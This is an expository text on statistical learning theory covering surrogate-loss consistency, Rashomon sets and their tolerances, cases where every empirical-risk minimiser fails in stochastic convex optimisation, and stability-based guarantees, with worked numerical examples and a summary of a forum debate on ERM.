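The best linear rule predicts +1 for positive x and errs on 10% of cases. Symmetry makes an added constant useless here, so it is enough to consider scores of the form wx. At w = 0, the slope of the surrogate risk is φ′(0), which is negative, times the average of yx, which is 0.9 · 0.05 − 0.1 · 1 = −0.055. The slope is therefore positive, and the risk falls as w becomes negative. Under logistic loss the minimum is near w = −1.2, with a risk of 0.68, compared with 0.74 at w = +1.2. The minimiser gets 90% of cases wrong, and more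 data would not help. A few distant points outweigh many near ones because the surrogate loss on a misclassified point grows with its distance from the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any convex surrogate, the minimiser's error can come arbitrarily close to 100% even if the best linear rule makes arbitrarily few errors.

They also give a condition that limits the hinge minimiser's error rate. Suppose some linear rule has all its scores between −B and B, and a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of cases. Its hinge loss is zero on the cases with that margin and at most B + 1 on the rest, so its average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν. The hinge minimiser's average is no higher, and average hinge loss is never below the error rate, so the minimiser's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. With B = 4 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 5%. In the table above, a margin of 1 at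 x = 0.05 requires a weight of 20, and the bound is 210%, which is useless. No convex surrogate can improve this worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of about two.

Newer work asks how a small but non-zero excess in surrogate risk translates into errors for a particular hypothesis class. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops bounds of the form

excess error + G₀₁ ≤ Γ(excess surrogate risk + G_φ)

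Each G is a "minimizability gap", the lowest risk in the class minus the lowest risk possible if a different member could handle each input. The function Γ grows like a square root near zero for the logistic loss and linearly for the hinge loss. Suppose an input has label +1 with probability 0.55. A score slightly below zero raises the error rate from 0.45 to 0.55, but the expected logistic loss is only 0.005 above its minimum, while the expected hinge loss is 0.10 above its minimum, the same as the excess error. Zhong also shows that the logistic bound becomes linear near the minimum if every label probability is at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

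The hinge loss has a corner, which slows optimisation. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, constructed smooth losses that are straight lines for margins between −1 and 1 and curves outside that range. Although smooth, these losses still have linear bounds. On CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small labelled images) with deliberately corrupted labels, they improved accuracy by 2.6% over cross-entropy, the multi-class version of log loss.

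Neither advance helps the linear classifier in the four-point example. The new losses are convex with a negative slope at zero, so they also favour the reversed rule. The bounds still hold because the gap for the logistic loss is 0.68, which is large enough to allow an error rate of 90%.

### Equal risk without equal behaviour

Even with the right loss, the risk summarises a hypothesis in a single number, so hypotheses with the same risk can make different predictions. For example, if a binary classifier is right on half of the cases, reversing all its answers gives a second classifier that also has 50% accuracy but disagrees with the first on every input.

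Classifiers with lower risks can disagree less. Where two yes/no classifiers disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. Two classifiers with 1% error each can disagree on at most 2% of cases, while two with 20% error each can disagree on as many as 40%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) includes a bound on conflicts between the best classifier and a near-optimal one.

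Classifiers can also agree on every yes/no answer while differing in their probabilities. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, show two such models on 400 examples. Their log losses are 0.41 and 0.42, but for one individual the first model estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40%. The models are interchangeable if the only decision is whether the risk exceeds 50%, but a doctor who treats anyone above 20% would treat this person only when using the second model. The model with the higher log loss is also slightly better at ranking cases by risk and at matching observed frequencies, so which model is best depends on the measure.

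### What a tolerance of 0.02 means

A near-optimal set depends on its loss in all these ways. Suppose three models predict probabilities for the same 100 cases. The Brier loss in the last column is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1.

| Model | Probability given to the actual outcome | Error rate | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
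| A | 0.9 in 90 cases, 0.1 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.6 in 90 cases, 0.4 in 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.9 in 87 cases, 0.45 in 13 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With ε = 0.02, the near-optimal set contains A and B under the error count but only C under log loss, even though the cases and models are the same. C makes more errors than A, but they are all near misses, while A is confidently wrong ten times. With ε = 0.15, the error-count set contains all three models and the log-loss set contains A and C.

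A tolerance of 0.02 means different things in the two columns. For the error count, it allows two extra mistakes per hundred cases. For log loss, it allows the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes to be about 2% lower in relative terms. With base-2 logarithms, the same tolerance would be 0.029. For the workshop, ε = 1 under squared loss means one squared day and keeps every prediction from 5 to 7 days. Under absolute loss, it means one day and keeps every prediction from about 0.7 to 6 days. If repairs were measured in hours, one squared day would become 576 squared hours, so a tolerance left at 1 would keep a far narrower range.

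Published definitions don't always make the unit of the tolerance ε clear. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* defines the set for any loss, with the error count and the exponential loss as examples. But it describes its typical tolerance as a drop in accuracy, and the tolerance translates directly into accuracy only when the loss is the error count. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* uses the error rate in its experiments, while *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses the Brier loss. Comparing the sizes of Rashomon sets across papers therefore requires checking the loss as well as ε. A definition in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* gives each performance measure its own tolerance, so it doesn't need a single unit.

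### A dispute over risk

Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory, a Bayesian approach to how models generalise, criticised the whole framework in a post on the forum LessWrong. Hoogland argued first that ERM hides the probabilistic nature of learning. Under Gaussian noise, squared loss is a rescaled negative log-likelihood, but ERM starts from the loss and leaves the noise assumption unstated. Hoogland conceded that this had done no practical harm, and that experimenting freely with losses had produced better learning machines than worrying about their justification. The second complaint was that risk discards information, as the two opposite classifiers show. Hoogland wanted learning theory to track other quantities alongside risk, such as the size of a model's weights.

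Hoogland added that near the minimum, hypotheses with similar risk must also be similar. This is true of yes/no classifiers if the minimum risk is close to zero, because of the limit on disagreement above. It fails when labels are noisy. For example, if every label is a fair coin toss, all classifiers have the minimum risk of 0.5, including the opposite pair.

Vinayak Pathak, who has written papers on ERM, replied in the comments that ERM solves a precisely posed problem and is not a general account of learning. That problem is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which asks for a small excess risk with high probability, whatever the source of the data. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, includes the loss in the definition by saying that an algorithm learns a class "with a loss ℓ". Pathak cited Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem as a step towards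 the one of interest. Someone who only needs good predictions need not first model the full distribution of inputs and answers. Pathak also argued that the best predictor can be deterministic, just as the best guess about a biased coin is always its more likely side. That example assumes the loss counts errors. Under log loss, the best prediction is the coin's bias, but ERM can handle this too, with hypotheses that output probabilities.

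Pathak accepted that PAC learning may be a poor model of real learning, mainly because it requires success even on the worst possible source. Neural networks work even in cases where PAC learning is provably impossible, so Pathak saw reason to look for a better definition. Hoogland agreed with everything in Pathak's reply, especially the suggestion that PAC learning is somewhat confused, and said the post was outdated and had been "trying a little too hard to be provocative". Pathak had not disputed that hypotheses with equal risk can behave differently.

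## Can a problem be learnable and every exact minimiser still fail?

In yes/no classification with the error count, every exact minimiser succeeds if any learner does, by the fundamental theorem. With many labels, however, one minimiser can learn quickly while another fails on the same data. With other losses, even a unique minimiser can have a high risk at every sample size, on problems that a learner with a slightly worse fit solves.

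### Two minimisers on the same data

Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2014), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, constructed a class for which the learner's success depends on how it breaks ties. In an example with 1,000 people, some of them may belong to a club whose membership is unknown. Each member's label is the complete membership list, and everyone else's label is "none". The class contains one hypothesis for each possible list, including the empty one, so it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses.

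Suppose the club is empty, and the sample is 100 people drawn at random, all with the label "none". Any list that leaves out these people fits the sample perfectly. One minimiser predicts an empty club and is right about everybody. Another predicts that everybody outside the sample is a member and is wrong about all of them, so its risk is about 0.90. Its risk falls only as the sample covers more people, and it needs about 3,000 examples to bring its expected risk down to 0.05.

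The first minimiser also does well when the club has members. It predicts an empty club unless some list has appeared as a label, and then it predicts that list, so one member in the sample is enough for it to identify the club. If members make up a share α or more of all cases, a sample of n examples misses them with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ. If they make up less, predicting an empty club has risk below α. For any club and any source, 93 examples are therefore enough for a risk of at most 0.05 with probability 0.99. The second minimiser can need far more than 3,000. If one person accounts for 90% of cases and the other 999 share the rest equally, its expected risk is still just above 0.05 after 6,900 examples. With infinitely many people, 93 examples are still enough for the first minimiser, but no sample size is enough for the second on every source.

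The VC dimension has two generalisations to many labels, and they differ greatly in the club example. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of points with a reference labelling that hypotheses in the class can match on any chosen subset while differing from it at every other point. Here it is 1,000, with "none" everywhere as the reference. The Natarajan dimension is stricter, requiring that hypotheses can switch freely at each point between two fixed labellings. It is 1 here, because one person's membership list determines everybody else's label. Daniely and colleagues proved that when a perfect rule exists, the graph dimension governs how many examples the worst minimiser needs. They also suggest, as a rough principle, that a good minimiser considers few hypotheses for any given truth. The first minimiser returns only the true list or the empty one, whereas the second could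 return almost any list if the club is empty.

Having few labels limits the gap between the two dimensions. With k labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times the Natarajan dimension, or about 16 times for ten labels. The club example has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labels, so the bound allows a much larger gap there.

### A sample without negatives

Even with two labels, every deterministic minimiser can fail if the sample contains only positive examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*. The risk still counts errors on all cases, but a minimiser is any hypothesis in the class that contains every example in the sample. One of their classes consists of the sets {1}, {2} and {1, 2, i} for every whole number i ≥ 3.

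Suppose the truth is {1, 2, i}, but i never occurs and the number 2 makes up only 1/n of the positive examples. With probability about 0.37, the sample contains a single 2 and otherwise only 1s. A minimiser must then return {1, 2, k} for some k. If it is deterministic and ignores the order of the examples, it returns the same k every time. If half of all cases from the source are this k, labelled negative, the minimiser's risk is 1/2.

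A learner that may disregard one example does better. It returns {1}, which is wrong only about the number 2, and this adds at most 1/n to its error. When 1 and 2 are both common, it returns {1, 2, k}, where k is the number of 1s in the sample. This count varies so much between samples that it rarely equals any particular negative example. Choosing k at random from a long list would also work, as would returning {1, 2} if the learner were allowed to go outside the class.

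### Stochastic convex optimisation

In both examples some minimiser succeeds, either through a lucky rule for ties or through randomness. Stochastic convex optimisation provides cases where no minimiser succeeds. A hypothesis is a vector w of d numbers with length at most 1. Each example z defines a loss f(w, z) that is convex in w, so between any two vectors the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those vectors. The loss also changes by at most the distance that w moves. Logistic regression is an instance if inputs and weights both have length at most 1.

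The empirical risk is an average of convex functions, so it is convex and every local minimum is global. Some learners have excess risk that falls like 1/√n in any dimension. One is stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the examples once, moves w a small step downhill on each example's loss, and returns the average of the vectors it visited.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that problems of this general kind can be learnable even though ERM fails. One of them, Sridharan, sets out the construction in a 2012 thesis, *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint*. Each example reveals a random half of the coordinates, and the loss of a vector w is its length measured on those coordinates alone. The zero vector always has zero loss. But with 10 examples and 1,024 coordinates, there is a 63% chance that at least one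 coordinate is never revealed. The vector of length 1 along that coordinate has zero empirical risk but a risk of 1/2, because half of all new examples will reveal the coordinate.

So far the zero vector is an equally good minimiser. To break the tie, the construction adds to the loss a small term, with a total weight of 0.01, that draws every coordinate towards 1. Nothing opposes this term on an unseen coordinate, so the minimiser moves out until its length is 1. Every vector of length 1 has a risk of at least 1/2, while the zero vector now has a risk of about 0.01. With infinitely many coordinates, the minimiser is unique and bad at every sample size with probability 1.

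The weakness of this construction is that it needs more than 2ⁿ coordinates, which is over 10³⁰ for 100 examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number to 6n, or 600 for 100 examples, by using directions in place of coordinates. A space of d dimensions has only d coordinate axes, but it contains at least 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. Each example contains a random half of these directions. The loss of w on an example is the larger of 1/2 and the largest component of w along any direction in the example. With at most d/6 examples, there is a better than even chance that some direction appears in none of them. The unit vector in this direction then has the minimum empirical risk of 1/2 but a risk of 3/4.

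Feldman also showed that smoother losses do not prevent the failure. If the losses can be arbitrarily steep, ERM can need infinitely many examples even in two dimensions. In the 6n-dimensional construction, however, the zero vector is again a minimiser, and a perfect one. Feldman left open whether a unique minimiser could fail in so few dimensions.

Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, settled how many examples ensure that every minimiser has low excess risk. The table gives orders of magnitude for an excess risk of α, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

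| Requirement | Examples | With d = 10,000 and α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Some learner succeeds | 1/α² | 10,000 |
| Every minimiser succeeds | d/α + 1/α² | 1,010,000 |
| The uniform deviation is at most α | d/α² | 100,000,000 |

Minimisers reach low population risk with far fewer samples than it takes to make the uniform deviation small. Carmon and colleagues explain the difference with coins. Distinguishing a coin with heads probability 1/2 + α from one with 1/2 − α takes about 1/α² tosses, while distinguishing heads probability α from 2α takes only about 1/α. Convexity makes comparing a bad hypothesis with the best one resemble the easier task, because a convex loss never falls below its tangent. Their guarantee also covers hypotheses whose empirical risk is within about α of the minimum.

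### A unique bad minimiser in 6n dimensions

In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) answered Feldman's question. For every sample size n, they construct a problem in dimension 6n where, with probability at least 1/2, the minimiser is unique and its excess risk exceeds a constant that does not depend on n. The same lower bound holds for every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum, and so for any hypothesis drawn at random from among them. In the older construction with 2ⁿ coordinates, some hypotheses with empirical risk extremely close to the minimum had low risk.

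Each example in the new problem is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to 2n, so a sample of n examples covers at most half of the numbers. The vector w has a message part with 2n coordinates, one for each number, and a code part with 4n coordinates.

An error-correcting code connects them. It turns each pattern of 2n plus and minus signs into a codeword of 4n signs, and any two codewords differ in at least a fixed share of their entries. An example with the number i penalises a code part that points towards a codeword whose pattern has a plus at position i. One pattern has a minus for each number in the sample and a plus for each of the others. No training example penalises its codeword, but at least half of all new examples do. If n = 3 and the sample is 2, 5 and 6, the pattern is + − + + − −, and any new example with the number 1, 3 or 4 penalises its codeword.

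At this stage the problem is a coded version of Feldman's, and the zero vector is still a good minimiser. The loss has to move the code part towards the bad codeword, which depends on the sample. Burla and Livni explain that adding a random push to each example cannot do this, because the average push on the sample stays close to its expected value, and no fixed expected push points towards every possible bad codeword.

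The construction makes the minimiser record the sample. Each example pushes the message coordinate of its own number down and all the others slightly up. The message part of the minimiser therefore has negative entries for the numbers in the sample and positive ones elsewhere, which is the sign pattern of the bad codeword. A linking term then converts the message into the codeword. This term is the maximum, over all possible patterns, of the pattern's match with the message part minus a small multiple of the match between the pattern's codeword and the code part. The pattern recorded in the message part attains this maximum, so the loss falls when the code part moves towards that pattern's codeword. The loss remains convex because the maximum of several linear functions is convex.

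Small squared terms keep w inside the unit ball and make the minimiser unique. They also give the empirical risk a curvature λ of order n^(−3/2), which explains why the tolerance has the same order. Any hypothesis whose empirical risk is within ε of the minimum lies at most √(2ε/λ) from the minimiser. If ε is a small enough fraction of λ, every such hypothesis is close enough to the minimiser to have high risk too.

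The theorem concerns rates. The constants in the proof guarantee an excess risk of less than 0.0001, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how badly ERM would do at a particular sample size.

### Why a worse fit succeeds

Regularised ERM solves the same problem. Suppose its penalty is (λ/2)·‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. No w is longer than 1, so the output's empirical risk is within λ/2 of the minimum, or within 1/√n if λ = 2/√n.

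In Burla and Livni's problem, the pull towards the bad codeword has a strength of order n^(−3/2). Without the penalty, only an equally weak squared term resists it, so the code part moves away from zero by a distance that does not shrink as n grows. The penalty is stronger by a factor of order n and keeps the code part within a distance of order 1/n from zero, where it does no harm. The learner accepts a slightly higher empirical risk and avoids the bad solution.

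For n = 10,000, where the dimension is 60,000, the scales are as follows if constants are ignored.

| Distance above the minimum empirical risk | What is known |
|---|---|
| Up to n^(−3/2) = 0.000001 | On some problem, every hypothesis this close fails |
| Between 0.000001 and 0.01 | Open: nobody has shown whether every hypothesis can fail |
| n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | On every problem, some hypothesis this close succeeds |

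The open range of tolerances spans a factor of 10,000. At the lower end, a near-optimal set may contain only bad hypotheses. At the upper end, it always contains a good one along with the bad ones.

Early stopping can work similarly. Gradient descent on the whole sample takes T steps of size η, and the product ηT measures how far training has gone. With n² steps of size n^(−3/2), the product is √n and the excess risk is of order 1/√n on every problem. Burla and Livni construct problems on which, beyond this point, the excess risk is at least of order √(ηT/n^(3/2)), until it reaches a constant. For n = 10,000, again ignoring constants, training is safe at a product of 100 but can overfit badly at 1,000,000.

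### Stability

A learner is stable if replacing one training example with another hardly changes the losses of its output. Let A(S) be the output on a sample S, and let S′ be the same sample with example zᵢ replaced by a fresh one. For A(S′), the old zᵢ is new data. The expected generalisation gap of A(S) therefore equals the average change in the loss on zᵢ when the learner trains on S′ instead of S. Call this change β, and suppose the learner's empirical risk is always within ε of the minimum. If h* is the best hypothesis in the class, then

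E[R(A(S))] ≤ E[R̂(A(S))] + β ≤ E[R̂(h*)] + ε + β = R(h*) + ε + β

The expected excess risk is at most ε + β, and the uniform deviation does not come into it.

For regularised ERM, replacing one of n examples changes the slope of the empirical risk by at most 2/n. The penalty has curvature λ, so the minimiser moves by at most 2/(λn). The loss on any example changes by no more than that, so β is at most 2/(λn), while ε is at most λ/2. A stronger penalty makes the learner more stable but worsens its fit. With λ = 2/√n, the two bounds are equal and add up to 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 examples in any dimension. Sridharan proves a bound with the same rate and a larger constant.

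The exact minimiser in Burla and Livni's problem is very unstable. Replacing one example usually changes a sign or two in the pattern. Because the code is designed to keep different messages far apart, this small change alters a fixed share of the entries in the codeword and changes the minimiser substantially.

Sridharan's thesis includes the theorem that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable learner has an empirical risk that approaches the minimum as the sample grows, whatever the source. So if a problem is learnable, some way of nearly minimising the empirical risk will learn it, even if exact minimisation fails. The learner has to choose the right near-minimiser, though, whereas in yes/no classification any of them will do. Stability alone is not enough, since a learner that ignores the data is perfectly stable. Sridharan also gives a near-minimiser that learns successfully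 but, whenever 0 and 1 are almost tied, chooses between them according to whether the sum of the sample is even or odd. Removing one example can then reverse its answer, so it is stable under some definitions but not others.

This account of regularisation differs from structural risk minimisation, where a penalty works by favouring smaller classes. In the problem with the hidden coordinates, restricting w to a ball does not produce uniform convergence, however small the ball is. No fixed radius suits every source either. If the loss measures the distance from w to an unknown centre, the best w may be zero for one source and have length 1 for another.

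### Ordinary problems

Burla and Livni acknowledge that their result covers all minimisers but not all problems. Their theorem shows that a bad problem exists for each n, but the problem's loss contains an error-correcting code and a maximum over 2²ⁿ patterns, and nobody would choose such a loss for making predictions. The theorem still rules out any proof that convexity alone makes a very low empirical risk sufficient. It does not directly apply to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights, and its lower bounds do not extend to smooth losses.

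Every minimiser succeeds in many familiar convex problems because uniform convergence holds, as Sridharan notes. It holds in any dimension if the loss depends on w only through a linear score, as in logistic regression or with the hinge loss, and inputs and weights have bounded length. This result does not cover the constructions because their losses depend on w in more complicated ways.

*On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin, 2023) identifies the source of any failure of ERM in regression with squared loss. The expected squared distance between a prediction and the true mean is the variance, which measures how much the prediction fluctuates between samples, plus the squared bias, which measures how far the average prediction is from the true mean. If the true mean at some input is 10, and ERM predicts 12 on average with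 a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error is 1 + 2² = 5.

Statisticians have known since the 1990s that ERM can fail to achieve the best worst-case error rate in very rich classes. Kur and colleagues proved that this shortfall comes from bias rather than variance. Their basic result, which assumes fixed inputs, Gaussian noise and a class that contains every average of its members, is that the variance of ERM is at most a constant times the best achievable error rate. In Burla and Livni's problem, however, the variance of the minimiser does not shrink to zero, because two independent samples almost always lead to different codewords at least a fixed distance apart.

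The result for squared loss extends to near-minimisers. If a function's empirical risk exceeds the minimum by no more than the best achievable error rate, its predictions on the sample inputs are close to the average prediction of ERM. All such functions therefore share most of ERM's bias, and swapping or averaging them would do little to correct it. The converse fails in very rich classes, where a function can predict almost the same values as the minimiser and still have a much higher empirical risk.

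Under the same assumptions, no other estimator can improve on ERM's error by more than a constant factor on every true function. Chatterjee first proved this in 2014. The constant is of order 1,000 in the proof by Kur and colleagues, compared with 165,000 in an earlier one, so another estimator's error could still be several hundred times smaller than ERM's on every function without contradicting the theorem.

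## What does a set of near-optimal hypotheses guarantee?

ERM can discard the best hypothesis in the class because of an unlucky sample. A near-optimal set with a large enough tolerance always contains that hypothesis, but also admits worse ones. Both facts follow from the uniform deviation Δ.

### The best member and the worst

Let ĥ be an empirical-risk minimiser and h* the hypothesis with the lowest risk. Then

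R̂(h*) ≤ R(h*) + Δ ≤ R(ĥ) + Δ ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 2Δ

The outer steps switch between risk and empirical risk, and each adds Δ to the bound. The middle step holds because no hypothesis has a lower risk than h*. The empirical risk of h* is therefore at most 2Δ above the minimum, so the near-optimal set contains h* whenever ε is at least 2Δ.

A similar chain limits the risk of any member h of the set:

| Step | Reason |
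|---|---|
| R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ | Risk and empirical risk differ by at most Δ |
| ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε + Δ | h is in the set |
| ≤ R̂(h*) + ε + Δ | ĥ has the lowest empirical risk |
| ≤ R(h*) + ε + 2Δ | Risk and empirical risk differ by at most Δ |

Every member of the set has an excess risk of at most ε + 2Δ, where ε is the tolerance and Δ is the largest gap between empirical and true risk for any hypothesis in the class. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound gives Δ ≤ 0.023 with 95% probability. A tolerance of 0.046 then keeps the best hypothesis in the set, and every member has an excess risk of at most 0.092. An exact minimiser has an excess risk of at most 2Δ, or 0.046.

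These are worst cases, and they cannot all occur on the same sample. If the set leaves out h*, every member has a lower empirical risk than h*, so each member's risk is below R̂(h*) + Δ, which is at most R(h*) + 2Δ. Therefore, either the set contains the best hypothesis, or every member has an excess risk below 2Δ. Losing h* is thus less serious for someone who only wants one good predictor than for someone who wants to make a claim about h*, for example that it must agree with all members wherever they agree with each other.

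### Choosing the tolerance

With Δ = 0.023, the trade-off looks like this:

| Tolerance ε | Must the set contain the best hypothesis? | Limit on a member's excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.046 |
| 0.010 | No | 0.056 |
| 0.023 | No | 0.069 |
| 0.046 | Yes | 0.092 |
| 0.100 | Yes | 0.146 |

Raising ε above 2Δ does not strengthen the guarantee that the set contains h* and only admits poorer hypotheses. A tolerance slightly below 2Δ is also enough, because h* does not depend on the sample, so the bound for a single hypothesis applies to it. Splitting the 5% failure probability between h* and the rest of the class gives a tolerance of 0.037 and a limit of 0.073 for the worst member. In the realisable case, a tolerance of zero is enough because a perfect rule makes no errors on any sample.

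In the ten-patient example, Δ is 0.12, so the derivation gives a tolerance of 0.24. The set then contains every threshold above 0.05 and up to 0.75, and its worst members have an excess risk of about 0.28. A tolerance of 0.1 would also have included the best threshold, 0.4, and reduced the worst excess risk to about 0.20. But a learner who does not know the source cannot tell that the smaller tolerance is enough.

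In practice, researchers usually choose ε by how much accuracy they are willing to give up, typically 1 to 3%, which can be much smaller than 2Δ. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth 4 on only 20 yes/no features. With 10,000 examples, the finite-class bound for that many trees is 0.049, so the guarantee requires a tolerance of 0.097. A tolerance of 0.03 would need about 105,000 examples. The bound is pessimistic because many of these trees make the same predictions, but there is no proof that a set with a 3% tolerance on a few thousand examples contains the best tree.

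### The set on the sample and the set on the source

The near-optimal set depends on the sample. The population set is its counterpart on the source and contains every hypothesis whose risk is within ε of the lowest risk in the class. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, call the two the empirical and the true Rashomon set. The two sets can have no hypothesis in common. With ε = 0 in the ten-patient example, the population set contains only the threshold 0.4, which the sample set leaves out.

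A larger tolerance on one side makes up for the difference. If H(ε) is the population set and Ĥ(ε) the sample set, the derivations above extend to

H(ε) ⊆ Ĥ(ε + 2Δ) and Ĥ(ε) ⊆ H(ε + 2Δ)

where ⊆ means that the set on the left lies inside the set on the right. With Δ = 0.023, a sample set with tolerance 0.066 contains every hypothesis whose excess risk is at most 0.02.

The correction falls from 2Δ to Δ if the limit is a fixed risk γ, such as an error rate of 30%, instead of a distance from an unknown minimum. Coupkova and Boutin call this the "anchored" version. It works because a hypothesis with risk at most γ has an empirical risk of at most γ + Δ. But somebody has to choose γ, and the set is empty if no hypothesis reaches it.

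Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, prove a recovery theorem for fixed limits in a finite class. For a loss between 0 and 1, every hypothesis in the population set has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an empirical risk of at most

γ + √( ln(C/δ) / (2n) )

C is any number at least as large as the number of hypotheses in the population set. The union bound can ignore all other hypotheses because the guarantee fails only if a good hypothesis looks bad on the sample. For the 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, counting the whole class gives a correction of 0.048. If only a million trees belong to the population set, the correction is 0.029. The size of the population set is usually unknown, so Donnelly and colleagues suggest estimating it on a separate part of the data, which makes the guarantee approximate for a finite sample.

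The theorem also corrects for the penalty that sparse-tree algorithms add to the empirical risk for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, a perfect tree with two leaves scores 0.02, so a limit of 0.01 would exclude it. Adding the largest possible total penalty to the limit prevents this. The enlarged sample set contains the population set, but it can also contain trees with a risk above γ.

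Donnelly and colleagues tested the theorem on data about reoffending, student dropout, credit and wine. They replaced the real labels with the predictions of two known trees, each of which labelled half of the data, and checked whether the sample set contained both trees in at least 90% of 100 random draws. The corrected sets exceeded this target on all four datasets at every sample size from 100 to 500,000, while the uncorrected sets left out necessary trees. More data did not fix this, because the leaf penalty does not shrink as the sample grows. The experiment used the true value of γ, which an analyst would have to guess.

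### A small change in the source

All these guarantees assume that the source doesn't change, but a small change weakens them only slightly. Let τ be the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the old and new sources. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, no hypothesis's risk changes by more than τ. A member's risk can rise by at most τ and the lowest risk in the class can fall by at most τ, so the member's excess risk grows by at most 2τ.

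*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* includes a theorem of this kind. A hypothesis within ε/2 of the best on the old source is within ε of the best on the new one if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sources (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most ε²/8, which keeps τ at most ε/4. For ε = 0.04, the divergence can be at most 0.0002 and τ at most 0.01, so the theorem covers only very small changes. A new underwater camera could easily cause a larger one. The theorem assumes that only the inputs change, while the answers to a given input keep the same distribution, but the argument with τ works for any change that keeps τ at most ε/4.

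The result bounds only excess risk, so if the new cases are harder, every hypothesis may do worse, even those close to the best. An exact minimiser's excess risk also grows by at most 2τ, but a set has the advantage that it can also contain the best hypothesis for the new source. That hypothesis has an excess risk of at most 2τ on the old source, so a sample set with a tolerance of 2Δ + 2τ includes it. With Δ = 0.023 and τ = 0.01, a tolerance of 0.066 is enough to include the best hypothesis for each source.

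The same reasoning applies to changes in the data. Changing K of the n examples moves each error rate by at most K/n, so raising ε by 2K/n keeps every member of the old set in the new one. In tests on four datasets, the old and new sets overlapped by more than 80% when 6% of the examples changed, and were nearly identical at 2%. But a 6% change adds 0.12 to ε, which is several times its usual value, so the new set can keep all the old members and still be much less selective.

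### When the uniform deviation does not shrink

Neither derivation gives a useful guarantee if Δ stays large. In Franc's example, the memorising rule has an empirical risk of zero and a risk of 0.8, so Δ is at least 0.8 for every sample size. Guaranteeing containment would require a tolerance of at least 1.6, which admits every hypothesis in the class because no error rate exceeds 1.

A much smaller tolerance is enough to include the best rule here. On a large sample, that rule's empirical risk is close to 0.2, so a tolerance of 0.25 almost certainly keeps it. But the set also contains the memorising rule, which has lower empirical risk. Choosing the best rule from the set therefore requires other information, such as fresh examples or a preference fixed in advance.

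Burla and Livni's convex problem has the same difficulty at a tolerance of order 1/√n. But a useful guarantee does not always require uniform convergence. Carmon and colleagues' result for convex problems also covers near-minimisers, and it needs far fewer examples than are needed to make Δ small.

### Finding the members

The guarantees apply to the complete set of near-optimal hypotheses, which is easy to compute for a few classes but requires a search for most others. For thresholds, sorting the readings and counting the errors in each gap is enough. In linear regression with squared loss, the near-optimal weight vectors fill an ellipsoid around the minimiser.

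Drawing hypotheses at random can find near-optimal ones if they are common. Coupkova and Boutin use random draws to estimate the proportion of a class that belongs to the set. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 draws estimate this proportion to within 0.01 with 95% probability, provided that each draw can be checked for membership. The proportion depends on how the draws are made, because an infinite class has no single natural way to weight its members equally. For straight-line classifiers separating two bell-shaped clouds of points in the plane, the proportion never fell below about 0.18 in their experiments. For decision trees, they cite proportions of around 10⁻³⁹ as among the larger ones, so random draws would almost never find a member.

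Exact algorithms for trees avoid checking every tree. Once a split divides the examples into two groups, the best way to handle one group does not depend on how the other is handled. The algorithm can therefore store the solution for a group and reuse it whenever that group recurs. It can also discard all trees that begin with a certain split if even the best completion would exceed the limit. TreeFARMS (2022) lists the whole set this way. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes a method that finds the best tree first and then produces the others in order of score, so a user can stop it after a chosen number of trees and still have the best ones. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also survey methods that compute only extremes, such as the fairest and least fair scores that any near-optimal model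 can have, without listing the set.

PRAXIS, the algorithm of Heile and colleagues, returns only trees whose score, counting errors and leaf penalties, is within a set limit, but it can miss some trees that qualify. To save time, it uses a fast heuristic to complete the tree on each side of a split, and it discards the split if the two scores add up to more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 points and the heuristic finds completions that score 40 and 65. PRAXIS discards the split because the total is 105. If the best completions score 36 and 60, their total of 96 is within the limit, and PRAXIS has missed every near-optimal tree that begins with that split.

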